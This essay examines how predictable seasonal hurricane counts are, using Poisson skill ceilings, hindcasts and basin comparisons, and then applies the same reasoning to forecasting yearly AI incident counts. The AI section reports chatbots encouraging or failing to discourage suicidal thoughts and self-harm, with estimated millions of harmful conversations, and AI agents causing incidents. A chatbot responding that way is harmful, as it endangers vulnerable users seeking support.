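Forecasts of El Niño that start before about May are much less accurate, which researchers call the spring predictability barrier. El Niño and La Niña usually fade in the northern spring. The next event, if there is one, has barely begun, and a few weeks of unusual winds over the Pacific can affect whether it grows. By June or July a developing event is easier to recognize. *Predictable Components of ENSO Evolution in Real-time Multi-Model Predictions*, a study of issued forecasts, found that the decay of an event is more predictable than its growth. Hurricane forecasts issued in April often depend on predicting the growth of an El Niño or La Niña.

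The barrier also appears in storm hindcasts. Vecchi and colleagues found that FLOR had significant skill over a noticeably larger share of the North Pacific and Atlantic storm regions in forecasts started in June than in those started in May. They attribute the increase to El Niño.

The variance in storm counts therefore has three parts at long lead times:

variance of the counts = rate variance known in April + rate variance that becomes known later + random variation

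For named storms from 2000 to 2026, the earlier Poisson calculation put the variance of the rates at 9.6 and the variance from random variation at 16.0. If half of the 9.6 depends on what the oceans and winds do after April, the best possible April forecast would have a skill score of 4.8 ÷ 25.6, or 0.19, compared with 0.38 for a forecaster who knew the full rate. The true share is unknown, but any share above zero lowers the maximum April score and makes good April forecasts harder to distinguish from useless ones.

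Vecchi (2011), in *Summary of the December 2011-initialized experimental forecasts*, makes the same distinction, calling uncertainty about future ocean conditions "climate noise" and uncertainty about how many hurricanes those conditions will produce "weather noise". Climate noise shrinks as the season approaches, but much of the weather noise remains.

Better models may weaken the spring barrier. The barrier was weaker in FLOR than in the laboratory's previous model, so it was partly a fault of the older model. When Vecchi and colleagues corrected FLOR's systematic errors in sea temperature and surface winds, its January forecasts of regional storm activity were about as good as the uncorrected April ones. These were all hindcasts, and nobody knows how much of the barrier a perfect model would remove.

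Some hindcasts started before the barrier still appear to have skill. Vecchi's experimental hybrid system used a climate model started in November and December to forecast the number of hurricanes in the next season. Its forecasts for 1982 to 2011 correlated at 0.52 with the actual counts. Only the last two of those 30 forecasts were issued before the season.

The yearly figures show that most of this correlation came from the Atlantic's change to an active phase in 1995. Forecasting each period's average every year, 4.5 hurricanes through 1994 and 7.9 afterwards, would have given a correlation of 0.54. Subtracting each period's average from the forecasts and outcomes lowers the system's correlation to 0.29. The system detected the change using ocean conditions, which shows some skill, but a ten-year mean would also have detected it within a few seasons.

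The forecasts issued for 2010, 2011 and 2012 were 8.0, 8.1 and 5.7 hurricanes, and 12, 7 and 10 formed. The typical error was 3.4 hurricanes, compared with 3.0 for using the mean of the previous ten seasons as the forecast. Three forecasts are too few to judge the system, but they add no evidence that it can forecast individual seasons so early.

### Correlations above the Poisson ceiling

HiRAM's correlation of 0.88 is difficult to reconcile with the Poisson ceiling. It implies that the model could account for 77% of the variance in hurricane numbers, but the Poisson formula gives a ceiling of 35% for 1990–2010, or a correlation of 0.59. At that ceiling, even a forecaster who knew the exact rate every year would have had only about a 0.2% chance of reaching 0.88.

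Adding three more seasons removed most of the conflict. The correlation for 1990–2013 was 0.72, and the same forecaster would have had about a 15% chance of reaching that. For seasons from 2000 on, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.68. A correlation that changes this much when three seasons are added can't establish a limit on how much can be known in advance.

The correlation for tropical storms fell less, from 0.89 to 0.85. The official counts of named storms give a ceiling correlation of about 0.66 for 1990–2013, and a perfect forecaster would have had about a 2% chance of reaching 0.85. This comparison is rough because Chen and Lin counted fewer storms than the official record, but the high correlation is some evidence that the Poisson ceiling is too low.

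A short test period can make several models look good at once. If the actual counts from 1990 to 2010 happened to fall close to their underlying rates, any model that estimated those rates well would have had an unusually high correlation. Both NeuralGCM and HiRAM may have benefited from this luck, so NeuralGCM's high score over the same seasons doesn't independently confirm HiRAM's.

Developers can also tune a climate model to past seasons, much as forecasters tuned their statistical equations. Zhang and colleagues, for example, adjusted the threshold for counting a spinning weather system as a storm so that the simulated totals better matched the record. This adjustment mostly affects the average count, but similar choices can also improve the correlation.

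The change to an active phase in 1995 also raised the correlations, because it appears in both the models' ocean data and the storm record. But it can't explain why a score would exceed the ceiling, because it increases the variance of the rates and so raises the ceiling too.

The conflict largely disappears over a longer period. The official record for 1990–2023 has an average of 14.7 named storms and a variance of 29. With Poisson noise, at most 49% of that variance is predictable, which limits the expected correlation to 0.70, almost exactly NeuralGCM's result. But NeuralGCM's estimates of each year's rate were probably imperfect, since it left out changes in the ocean after 1 July. Either its result was partly luck, or the true noise is a little smaller than Poisson.

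The results are also consistent with much less random variation. If random variation in hurricane numbers is typically only 1.7 hurricanes, a perfect forecaster could expect a correlation of about 0.86, and 0.88 would be unremarkable. The later fall to 0.72 would then mean that the model had failed to use much of the available information. *Seasonal Predictability of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (2018) concluded from FLOR's hindcasts that storm activity is probably more predictable than the system's skill so far suggested, which supports the idea that forecasts can improve. Correcting sea-temperature errors and starting from realistic land and atmospheric conditions significantly improved the hindcasts.

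### The signal-to-noise paradox

A perfect-model test should give an optimistic estimate of forecasting skill, because a real forecast contains model errors as well as noise. But in some cases a model's average forecast correlates better with the real world than with the model's own runs, which researchers call the signal-to-noise paradox. *Signal-to-noise and predictable modes of variability* (Hodson, 2023) describes this paradox in forecasts of European winters.

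The paradox can occur if a model reproduces the right signal but makes it too weak compared with the noise. Suppose signal accounts for only 10% of the variance in each run. The average of many runs should then have a correlation of about 0.32 with any single run, the square root of 0.1. If the real world has a stronger signal, the same average could have a correlation of 0.6 with actual outcomes. Researchers summarize this with the ratio of predictable components:

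ratio = correlation with the real world ÷ √(signal's share of the variance in the model)

The ratio here is 0.6 ÷ 0.32, or 1.9, compared with 1 for a perfect model. If the true ratio for hurricanes is above 1, perfect-model tests underestimate how predictable hurricanes are. Forecasters would then need more runs to isolate the signal and would have to scale it up before issuing a forecast.

In *High prediction skill of decadal tropical cyclone variability in the North Atlantic*, Monerie, Feng and colleagues (2025) report the paradox for tropical storms over much longer periods than a season. They used hindcasts from the Met Office's decadal forecasting system, with ten runs for each start year from 1960 to 2021, and averaged the storm counts over the second to ninth years of each run. The ratio was 1.83 for the tropical Atlantic and 1.65 for the eastern Pacific. The system had low skill at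 a lead time of one year.

The decadal result rests on little independent data, because about 60 years contain only seven or eight separate eight-year periods. Part of the skill came from long-term trends. When Monerie and colleagues removed the trends, the correlation remained high in the tropical Atlantic but fell sharply in the eastern Pacific. They compared the forecasts with storms in a reconstruction of past weather, and they caution that the observed storm record could differ from it.

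Short records can also create the appearance of a paradox. In *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability*, Shi, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found that an ensemble can seem to have too much spread because the test covers too few years. They consider 20 hindcasts too few to assess seasonal skill, and many hurricane tests have barely more than that.

The evidence for a paradox in a single season's storm count is weak. The six European systems underestimated the effect of El Niño, and Mei and colleagues' model had too much random variation. Either fault could produce a ratio above 1. A rough calculation for HiRAM gives no clear sign of a ratio above 1. If its runs varied randomly by 1.7 hurricanes and its total variance matched the real Atlantic's, the ratio was about 1.0 for 1990–2010 and 0.8 for 1990–2013.

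In *Dynamical Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity*, Zhang, Murakami and colleagues (2019) compared the predictable share of storm activity in July hindcasts with that in observations, region by region. They measured activity by the number of days with storms, so their results don't establish how predictable the Atlantic's total storm count is. They also found that small uncertainties in the starting conditions significantly affected both the forecasts and their measured skill. They traced the less predictable activity mainly to the atmosphere, not to sea temperature, so better ocean forecasts alone would not make it predictable.

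## Major hurricanes, landfalls and other oceans

If chance sets the limit on how accurate seasonal forecasts can be, rarer storms should be harder to forecast, unless El Niño and the other drivers affect them more strongly than common ones. Colorado State's August forecasts fit this pattern, with the most skill for named storms, less for hurricanes and the least for major hurricanes. But in the western Pacific, the strongest typhoons are easier to forecast than typhoons in general.

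The ceiling formula shows why the strength of the drivers matters. Suppose the rate averages λ storms a season and typically departs from that average by a fraction v of it. The variance of the rates is then v²λ², and the ceiling becomes

skill ceiling = v²λ ÷ (1 + v²λ)

For named storms from 2000 to 2026, v was about 0.19. The table gives the ceiling if every other rate had also varied by 19%, the ceiling estimated from the counts, and the skill of Colorado State's August forecasts against the period's own mean.

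| | Average per season | Ceiling if the rate varies by 19% | Ceiling estimated from the counts | August skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named storms | 16.0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | +0.52 |
| Hurricanes | 7.4 | 0.22 | 0.33 | +0.46 |
| Major hurricanes | 3.4 | 0.11 | 0 | +0.34 |
| US hurricane landfalls | 1.6 | 0.06 | | |
| US major hurricane landfalls | 0.5 | 0.02 | | |

The August scores fall in the expected order, but the differences between them are small for a sample of 27 seasons. All three scores also exceed their ceilings, especially the one for major hurricanes.

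### Major hurricanes

The outcomes in NOAA's verification table, with 2025 and 2026 added, average 3.37 major hurricanes a season with a variance of 3.01, so the ceiling formula gives 1 − 3.37/3.01, or −0.12. A real ceiling can't be negative, so this result implies that none of the variation is predictable. Yet Colorado State's August forecasts had a mean squared error of 1.93, compared with 2.90 for predicting the period's average every year, a skill score of +0.34. Against the mean of the previous ten seasons, their skill score was +0.41 from 2010 on.

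The formula's estimate is the weaker evidence. With 27 seasons, a 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 0 to about 0.40, so the counts alone can't rule out a score of 0.34. The forecasts' correlation of 0.64 with the outcomes is also direct evidence that the rate changes from year to year. If the rate were constant, a correlation that high would have a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. Part of the skill comes from 2005, when two major hurricanes had formed before the August forecast. Without that season, the correlation is 0.58 and the skill score is +0.21.

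The forecasters were probably also lucky. Someone who knew every rate exactly would expect a mean squared error of about 3.4 and would have only about a 5% chance of an error as low as 1.93. If the forecasters typically missed the rate by one hurricane, that chance falls to about 1%. NOAA's August midpoints had an error of 2.2 and Tropical Storm Risk's had an error of 2.0, but the groups would have shared any luck.

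Random variation smaller than Poisson may help to explain the August scores for named storms, but it would make little difference for major hurricanes. Suppose the number of named storms varies around its rate with only 80% of the Poisson variance, and each storm has the same independent 21% chance of becoming a major hurricane. The variance in the number of major hurricanes would still be 96% of its Poisson value, because chance also affects whether each storm becomes a major hurricane.

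The same luck could explain both the low ceiling and the high skill score. If the counts fell unusually close to their rates by chance, they would vary less than expected, which would lower the estimated ceiling. The forecasts would also miss by less, which would raise their skill score. A regression of the outcomes on the August forecasts suggests that the rate typically differed from its average by about 1.1 major hurricanes. If so, the true ceiling would be about 0.27, and the variance of the counts would be 3.01 or lower in about 9% of 27-season periods.

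The early forecasts show no such skill. From 2000 to 2025 they scored −0.38 against the period's mean. A climate model did better at a similar lead time, but only in hindcasts. *Seasonal Forecasts of Tropical Cyclones Using GFDL SPEAR and HiFLOR-S* (Murakami, Delworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 25 km grid cells, fine enough to simulate intense storms, on the seasons from 1992 to 2020. The model's forecasts of Atlantic major hurricanes had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with the outcomes, even when they started in April. (A rank correlation compares how the forecasts and the outcomes order the seasons from quietest to busiest.) A coarser model from the same laboratory had correlations in the same range for all named storms. If major hurricanes are as predictable as named storms despite being much rarer, the drivers must affect them more strongly. That is plausible, since El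 Niño's wind shear can stop a storm that has already formed from strengthening.

### Hurricanes that strike the United States

An average of 1.6 hurricanes a year, 0.5 of them major, struck the continental United States from 1900 to 2020, according to Klotzbach and colleagues. Landfall forecasters have to account for both the randomness in how many storms form and the winds that steer each one.

Colorado State has published landfall probabilities since August 1998, when it introduced a model that divided the coast from Texas to Maine into 11 regions, as described in Colorado State University's *New Colorado State Landfall Probability Prediction Model* (1998). The team now counts the storms that passed within 50 miles of each state, county or island from 1880 to 2020 and fits a Poisson distribution to get a long-term rate. The probability of at least one storm is

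1 − e^(−rate)

The team then adjusts the probability according to its forecast of ACE west of 60°W, the part of the Atlantic nearest the US coast. It calculates this as a share of its forecast for the whole basin, using a larger share for La Niña than for El Niño.

In April 2026, Colorado State put the probability of a major hurricane strike at 32%, compared with a long-term probability of 43%. These probabilities imply an average of 0.39 strikes per season instead of 0.56, a reduction of 31%. Its forecast of ACE for the whole Atlantic was 27% below average, and the expected El Niño probably accounts for the rest of the reduction in strikes.

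The method assumes that a busier western Atlantic brings proportionally more landfalls. It doesn't forecast the steering winds, so it can't predict a season in which storms form but turn away from land.

Such probabilities are very hard to verify. Suppose the true chance of a major hurricane strike is 33% in half of all seasons and 53% in the other half, and a forecaster always knows which kind of season is coming. The forecaster's Brier score would be 0.235, compared with 0.245 for someone who forecasts 43% every year. The resulting skill score of 0.04 would take about 200 seasons to detect reliably.

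In 2025 ACE west of 60°W was 100, or 37% above average, but no hurricane struck the continental United States. Klotzbach and colleagues write that they would have expected more landfalls, given both the predicted and the actual activity. If the landfall rate had risen in proportion, from 1.6 to 2.2 hurricanes per season, the probability of no landfalls would have been about 11%. In 2026 the Atlantic's only hurricane, Isaias, struck Florida. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that its winds peaked at 120 miles per hour but that it had weakened to Category 2 when it came ashore near Destin. Although Isaias had been a major hurricane, it therefore did not produce the major hurricane landfall to which Colorado State had given a 32% chance.

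The share of storms that reach land also varies widely. In 2020, 12 of the 30 named storms made landfall in the continental United States, compared with 1 of 13 in 2025. Colorado State University says the 2020 count broke a record of 9 set in 1916.

### Tests of landfall forecasts

The most direct comparison between landfalls and basin totals comes from a climate model. In *Forecasting tropical cyclone landfall using ECMWF’s seasonal forecasts from System 4*, Bergman, Magnusson and colleagues (2017) tracked simulated storms in 51 runs for each season from 1981 to 2014 and counted how many came ashore. Each run started on 1 May, and almost all were hindcasts. The researchers also estimated how much of the variance in the model's own counts was signal, and therefore potentially predictable.

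| | Rank correlation with outcomes | Potentially predictable share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic named storms | 0.57 | 26% |
| Atlantic hurricanes | 0.55 | 20% |
| US landfalls, all named storms | 0.29 | 14% |
| US landfalls, hurricanes | 0.11 | 9% |

Both columns fall as the events become rarer, as the theory predicts. The forecasts were on the correct side of average in 76% of seasons for named storms but in only 56% for US hurricane landfalls, little better than a coin toss. The uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.2 to 0.4. Starting the forecasts later helped somewhat. For the peak months of August to October, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.30 for US hurricane landfalls and from 0.62 to 0.77 for Atlantic hurricanes when the forecasts started in August.

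Tracking simulated storms to the coast did not measurably improve the model's landfall forecasts. Its forecast of the total number of named storms in the basin correlated with actual landfalls as well as its forecast of landfalls did. Even a perfect forecast of that total would have predicted landfalls poorly, because the actual number of named storms correlated at only about 0.4 with the number of US landfalls.

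The model's estimate of what is predictable isn't exact. Its runs differed too much from one another in the number of US storm landfalls. Its forecasts typically missed that number by 3.5 when predicting its own runs, but by only 3.0 when predicting real landfalls. Landfalls may therefore be more predictable than the table implies.

El Niño also affects landfalls more than a uniform 19% variation in rates would suggest. Bergman and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has a 66% chance of two or more hurricane landfalls during La Niña but only 28% during El Niño. If landfall counts follow a Poisson distribution, those probabilities correspond to average rates of about 2.3 and 1.0 per season. If half of all seasons had the higher rate and half the lower, the skill ceiling would be just under 0.2, so most of the variation in landfalls would still be due to chance.

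The model's skill also depended on geography. It had some skill for landfalls on the Gulf coast but none for the US East Coast. Gulf landfalls were easier to forecast than landfalls on the whole US coast, even though there are fewer of them, so the number of landfalls alone does not determine skill.

Tropical Storm Risk forecasts ACE over US land, which counts storms' winds only while they are ashore. From December to July it scales its forecast for the tropical Atlantic by the share of activity that has historically reached land. In August it uses the July steering winds, assuming they will persist. Tropical Storm Risk's *TSR Forecast Methodology* gives the August method a correlation of 0.54 with outcomes from 1980 to 2022, enough to explain 29% of the variance. This is much better than the climate model's results, but the group calculated it by applying the method to past seasons, more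 than half of which came before it published the method in 2005.

The accuracy of forecasts for other small areas depends just as heavily on single storms. For October and November 2025, Colorado State's equation predicted 12 units of ACE in the Caribbean, compared with an average of 8. The total was 28, all of it from Hurricane Melissa.

### Typhoons in the western Pacific

The western North Pacific gives the clearest evidence that rare events are not always harder to forecast. Hurricanes there are called typhoons, and intense typhoons are equivalent to major hurricanes. The forecasts of intense typhoons and ACE that Tropical Storm Risk issued from 2003 to 2022 had low skill in early May, but by early July their correlations with the outcomes were 0.45 to 0.80. Its forecasts of all typhoons reached a correlation of only 0.39, even in August. *Seasonal Tropical Cyclone Forecasting* also rates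 the July forecasts of ACE and intense typhoons from 2003 to 2018 as good.

The likely reason is that El Niño affects how intense typhoons become more than how many form. It weakens the trade winds over the tropical western Pacific, which increases the spin of the air near the surface and reduces wind shear where typhoons intensify. The region's ACE is usually 200 or less in years with a clear La Niña and 400 or more in years with a clear El Niño. Tropical Storm Risk finds that the temperature of the central Pacific from August to October accounts for 82% of the year-to-year variance in ACE. Chance can therefore explain less than a fifth of the variance, and most of the difficulty of forecasting in May comes from not knowing what El Niño will do.

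The number of typhoons is hard to forecast, even though the western North Pacific has far more storms than the Atlantic. *Western North Pacific Tropical Cyclones*, a study of the Met Office's seasonal model, puts the basin's share of the world's tropical cyclones at more than a third. Colorado State's August forecasts of Atlantic hurricanes had a correlation of 0.68 with the outcomes from 2000 to 2026, compared with 0.39 for typhoons. A higher storm count reduces the share of the variation due to chance only if the drivers of storm activity change the rate enough.

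For this basin, Tropical Storm Risk publishes only correlations, which don't show whether the forecasts were more accurate than a recent average. Typhoons can form at any time of year, so the July forecasts include activity that has already occurred. Both factors can make the forecasts look better, but they apply to all of the targets, so they don't easily explain why intense typhoons were more predictable than typhoons in general.

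### The eastern Pacific in 2026

The El Niño that suppressed Atlantic hurricanes in 2026 increased hurricane activity in the eastern Pacific, where El Niño reduces wind shear. In May, NOAA forecast 15 to 22 named storms and 5 to 9 major hurricanes there, with a 70% chance of above-normal activity in the eastern and central Pacific (Scientific American, *NOAA predicts quieter Atlantic hurricane season for 2026*, 2026). The season produced 20 named storms, 10 hurricanes and 8 major hurricanes, according to WeatherNation. Combined ACE for the eastern and central Pacific was 359.5, above the previous record of 318, set in 2018.

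Both storm counts fell within NOAA's ranges. The major hurricane forecast is more impressive because an average season has only four. If the expected number were four, a season would have eight or more major hurricanes about 5% of the time, compared with 40% if it were seven, the middle of NOAA's range. The named storm forecast is weaker evidence of skill, because even if the expected number had been exactly 18.5, the middle of the range, only about 65% of seasons would have had 15 to 22 storms.

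This success is also not independent of the correct forecast of a quiet Atlantic, because both depended on predicting the same El Niño.

### Why the basins are hard to compare

Hindcasts suggest that the eastern Pacific may be the most predictable of the three basins. Murakami and colleagues report rank correlations for storm numbers of 0.4 to 0.8 there, 0.4 to 0.6 in the Atlantic and 0.4 to 0.5 in the western North Pacific. *Seasonal Tropical Cyclone Forecasting* reports that both hindcasts and issued forecasts have shown skill in other parts of the world, but this finding is too general to test the theory in, for example, the Australian region.

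Differences in forecast skill between ocean basins may reflect faults in the models as much as natural limits on prediction. The Met Office model fails to predict year-to-year changes in storm activity south of Japan because its storms there respond to El Niño in the wrong direction. It does better in the South China Sea, where its storms respond in the right direction. Murakami and colleagues found that their laboratory's new model, SPEAR, did better than its predecessor on at least 75% of the measures of storm activity in the western North Pacific but on only about a quarter of them in the eastern Pacific. The natural limits were the same for both models, so these differences must come from the models or from how the researchers set them up.

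In the Atlantic, SPEAR was better than its predecessor at predicting most of the winds, temperatures and other conditions that affect storms, but worse at predicting the storms. The 2023 season, when a strong El Niño coincided with a very warm Atlantic, shows how this can happen. That spring, SPEAR predicted about 12 storms for July to November. A model with finer resolution that used SPEAR's own forecast of sea temperatures predicted about 17, the actual number. In experiments, removing El Niño increased the number of storms by 64% in SPEAR and 44% in the finer model, while removing the Atlantic's unusual warmth reduced it by 37% in SPEAR and 55% in the finer model.

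The evidence therefore supports the general theory that skill depends on how far the drivers move the rate compared with the random variation around it, but not the simpler rule that rarer events are always less predictable. The general theory is harder to refute, though, because a stronger or weaker driver could explain almost any score. To test it properly, researchers need to measure the drivers' effect separately from the forecasts, as Tropical Storm Risk did for El Niño and typhoons. That would take a very long record for US hurricane landfalls, which number fewer than two a year.

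## Forecasting the number of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn largely from the press, lists 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. A forecast that assumed the same percentage growth as the year before would have come within 3% of the totals for both 2024 and 2025. Chance matters much less for a count of several hundred than for the few major hurricanes in a season. It is harder to forecast how long the growth will last, how much harm journalists will report and how the database's editors will count it.

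### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database launched in 2020 and records cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Members of the public submit reports, and editors decide whether AI was involved enough to qualify. It favours English-language media and prominent cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses the database as its main source and reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. Several articles often describe the same incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025.

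The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second count. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Language models pick out both from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day.

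Stanford HAI reports that the OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. That average works out to about 3,900 incidents a year, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

Some laws also require companies to report incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. California's law applies to a few leading developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports, so forecasters can't rely on the reports for a yearly total.

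### Baselines for a growing count

The hurricane method starts with the mean and variance of past counts. The AI Incident Database had 91 incidents for 2022 when Surfshark (2023), a cybersecurity company, collected the data in June 2023, and 98 in later data. With the later figure, the annual counts for 2022 to 2025 have a mean of 210.5 and a variance of about 13,300, which is 63 times the mean. Under the ceiling formula used for hurricanes, up to 98% of that variance would be predictable, but nearly all of the variance comes from the upward trend. The count grew by 52% in 2023, 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

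Four simple forecasts, each using only earlier years, would have done very differently:

| Forecast | 2024 (outcome 233) | 2025 (outcome 362) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all previous years since 2022 | 124 | 160 | 162 |
| Last year's count | 149 | 233 | 109 |
| Last year's count plus last year's increase | 200 | 317 | 39 |
| Last year's percentage growth continued | 227 | 364 | 5 |

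A long-run mean is a reasonable baseline for hurricanes because their number varies around a level that changes slowly. When a count keeps growing, the mean falls further behind every year, and almost any forecast beats it. Repeating last year's count takes no skill, but its skill score against the mean is +0.55, about the same as Colorado State's early forecasts of named storms scored against an outdated average. A forecaster of AI incidents should instead have to beat a forecast of continued growth.

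The typical miss of 5 was lucky, however. Forecasting that last year's growth will continue means multiplying last year's count by its ratio to the year before, which magnifies chance variation in either count. Even if the true rate had grown by the same percentage every year, with only Poisson variation in the counts, this method would typically have missed by about 50.

The method also used figures that nobody had at the time. Our World in Data warns in *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) that totals for past years keep changing as the database grows. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists the 148 entries that the database's editors added from May to July 2026 and gives dates for most of the incidents. At least 37 of them happened in 2025. Stanford HAI published its figure of 362 in April, before these were added, so the 2025 total should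 now be at least 399, and the growth forecast of 364 looks much less accurate.

Late additions make the latest year look quieter than it was, much as sparse shipping left some early hurricanes unrecorded, though editors can still add the missing incidents. A forecast therefore has to specify the date on which the total will be checked. If the total grows by the same percentage as it did from 233 to 362, it will reach 562 for 2026, but the first total published for that year could be well below the revised total a year later.

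The pace of new entries doesn't show whether 562 is about right, because about two fifths of the dated entries from May to July that could be checked concerned incidents from before 2026. The database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Atherton. The entry numbers imply 109 more from February to April, and another 148 followed from May to July. By 19 September the latest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697, which implies a pace of about 500 a year since November.

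Assuming that growth will continue at the same rate is also not a reliable baseline for every series. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that tracks published reports of cyberattacks in which attackers used or probably used AI, lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024 and 80 for 2025. Applying the growth rate from 2023 to 2024 again would have given a forecast of 146 for 2025, further from the outcome than repeating the 2024 count of 27. The same method gives 237 for 2026. The site had 177 by 17 November, a pace of about 200 for the year, so the growth forecast for 2026 will probably be much closer than repeating the 2025 count of 80.

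### Where chance takes over

If incidents occur independently and the expected number is 400, the Poisson distribution gives a typical random variation of 20, or 5%. Uncertainty about growth is larger. Starting from 362, growth of 45% would give 525 incidents in 2026 and growth of 65% would give 597. The difference of 72 is three times the random variation of about 24 at those counts.

Random variation matters more for severe incidents because they are rarer. With 4 expected in a year, the typical random variation is 2, or 50%. Even if the underlying risk never changed, about 9% of years would have one or none, and about 5% would have eight or more. Major hurricanes are hard to forecast for the same reason.

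Growth is hard to detect when counts are small. If the expected number of severe incidents rises by 55% from one year to the next, from 4 to 6.2, there is still about a 30% chance that the second year's count will be no higher than the first's. The same percentage rise from 400 to 620 would be unmistakable.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database, counts 10 incidents with a high impact on national security in 2023 and 29 in 2024. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain that increase, but it leaves the size of the underlying growth very uncertain. If both counts are Poisson, a 95% interval for the growth factor is 1.4 to 6. Extrapolating that growth gives a 2025 forecast anywhere from about 40 to 170 incidents.

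Forecasters also need an agreed definition of a severe incident. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that experts discussed in 2024 how to define "serious" incidents but did not settle on a standard. Major hurricanes are also rare, but they are defined by a fixed wind-speed threshold.

### Reports are not the same as harm

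Satellites detect hurricanes regardless of public interest, but an AI incident usually enters a database only if it interests a journalist and then someone who submits it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that such data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where this can be checked, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The database listed 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month, while companies reported 0 to 22 collisions a month to the state. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and at most 0.20 after allowing for delays of up to six months.

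Chance explains part of this weak result. If California averaged 8 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and journalists reported one in twelve at random, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The observed correlation of 0.12 is well below that, so press coverage probably didn't follow the number of collisions closely. The database also includes incidents that weren't collisions and some from outside California.

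The second difference from storms is exposure, the amount of AI use that could lead to harm. More people use AI every year, while the Atlantic stays the same size. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. This kind of growth could increase the number of incidents even if each use becomes safer.

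Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these effects for one kind of harm. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
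| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

The estimated risk per conversation fell, although the database entries alone suggest a rapidly worsening problem. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. Allowing for this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that the risk had risen. They assigned the remaining 31% to trends too close to flat to classify.

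Database entries in the same table can have little in common. The two entries for 2024 each describe one person's suicide. The 12 entries for 2025 include an OpenAI statement about its users and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. The researchers' software estimated that these 12 entries together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm.

Researchers disagree about what the rising totals mean. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats them as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. Abraham and colleagues warn that the totals are likely to make people think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes two opposing biases. Public attention increases reporting, but as AI becomes routine, journalists may ignore incidents they would once have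 covered. The study suggests that underreporting is probably much the larger effect. A forecaster has to predict how both biases will change, and the totals alone can't distinguish changes in reporting from changes in harm.

Changes in method can also create a false trend. Since November 2024, the OECD has used language models to classify events, and it has been reclassifying older events the same way. Its earlier definition, in its *Event Registry data*, included events that might or might not cause harm. Duplicates are also a problem. The monitor links articles to an event for only four days, so later articles about the same event are likely to appear as separate events.

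The choice of definition can change the number of AI incidents by a factor of a hundred. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an Axios report about incidents involving AI agents, which can act on computers without step-by-step instructions. Most of those incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. A forecast of "AI incidents" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the database and its rules for counting incidents.

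### How clustering widens the range

Forecasters found little sign that hurricanes cluster enough to make season totals vary more than a Poisson distribution implies. AI incidents probably do cluster that much, because one flaw in a popular model can affect many users at once and a successful scam can spread quickly.

A numerical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a year has an average of 300 independent causes of AI incidents. Of these, 290 lead to one incident each and 10 lead to 11 each, for an expected total of 400. If the number of causes of each kind follows a Poisson distribution, each contributes its average number multiplied by the square of the incidents per cause. The variance of the total is

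290 × 1² + 10 × 11² = 1,500

The typical random variation is the square root of this, about 39, compared with 20 if incidents were independent. The 70% range is then roughly 360 to 440. A forecaster who assumed independence would give a 70% range of 379 to 421, which would contain the outcome only about 42% of the time.

Clustering is an even bigger problem when the expected count is small. If 4 severe incidents are expected and they occur independently, the chance of a year with none is about 2%. If they always come in pairs, the chance is about 14%. A year without severe incidents would then be weak evidence that safety had improved.

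Database editors also create clusters of entries through their choice of research projects, which is hard to predict from the state of AI. One editor, Atherton, became interested in manipulated videos around Kosovo's elections and worked backward through local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurred in a place.

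Abraham and colleagues used a negative binomial model for incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Their main version sets the variance at

mean + 1.5 × mean²

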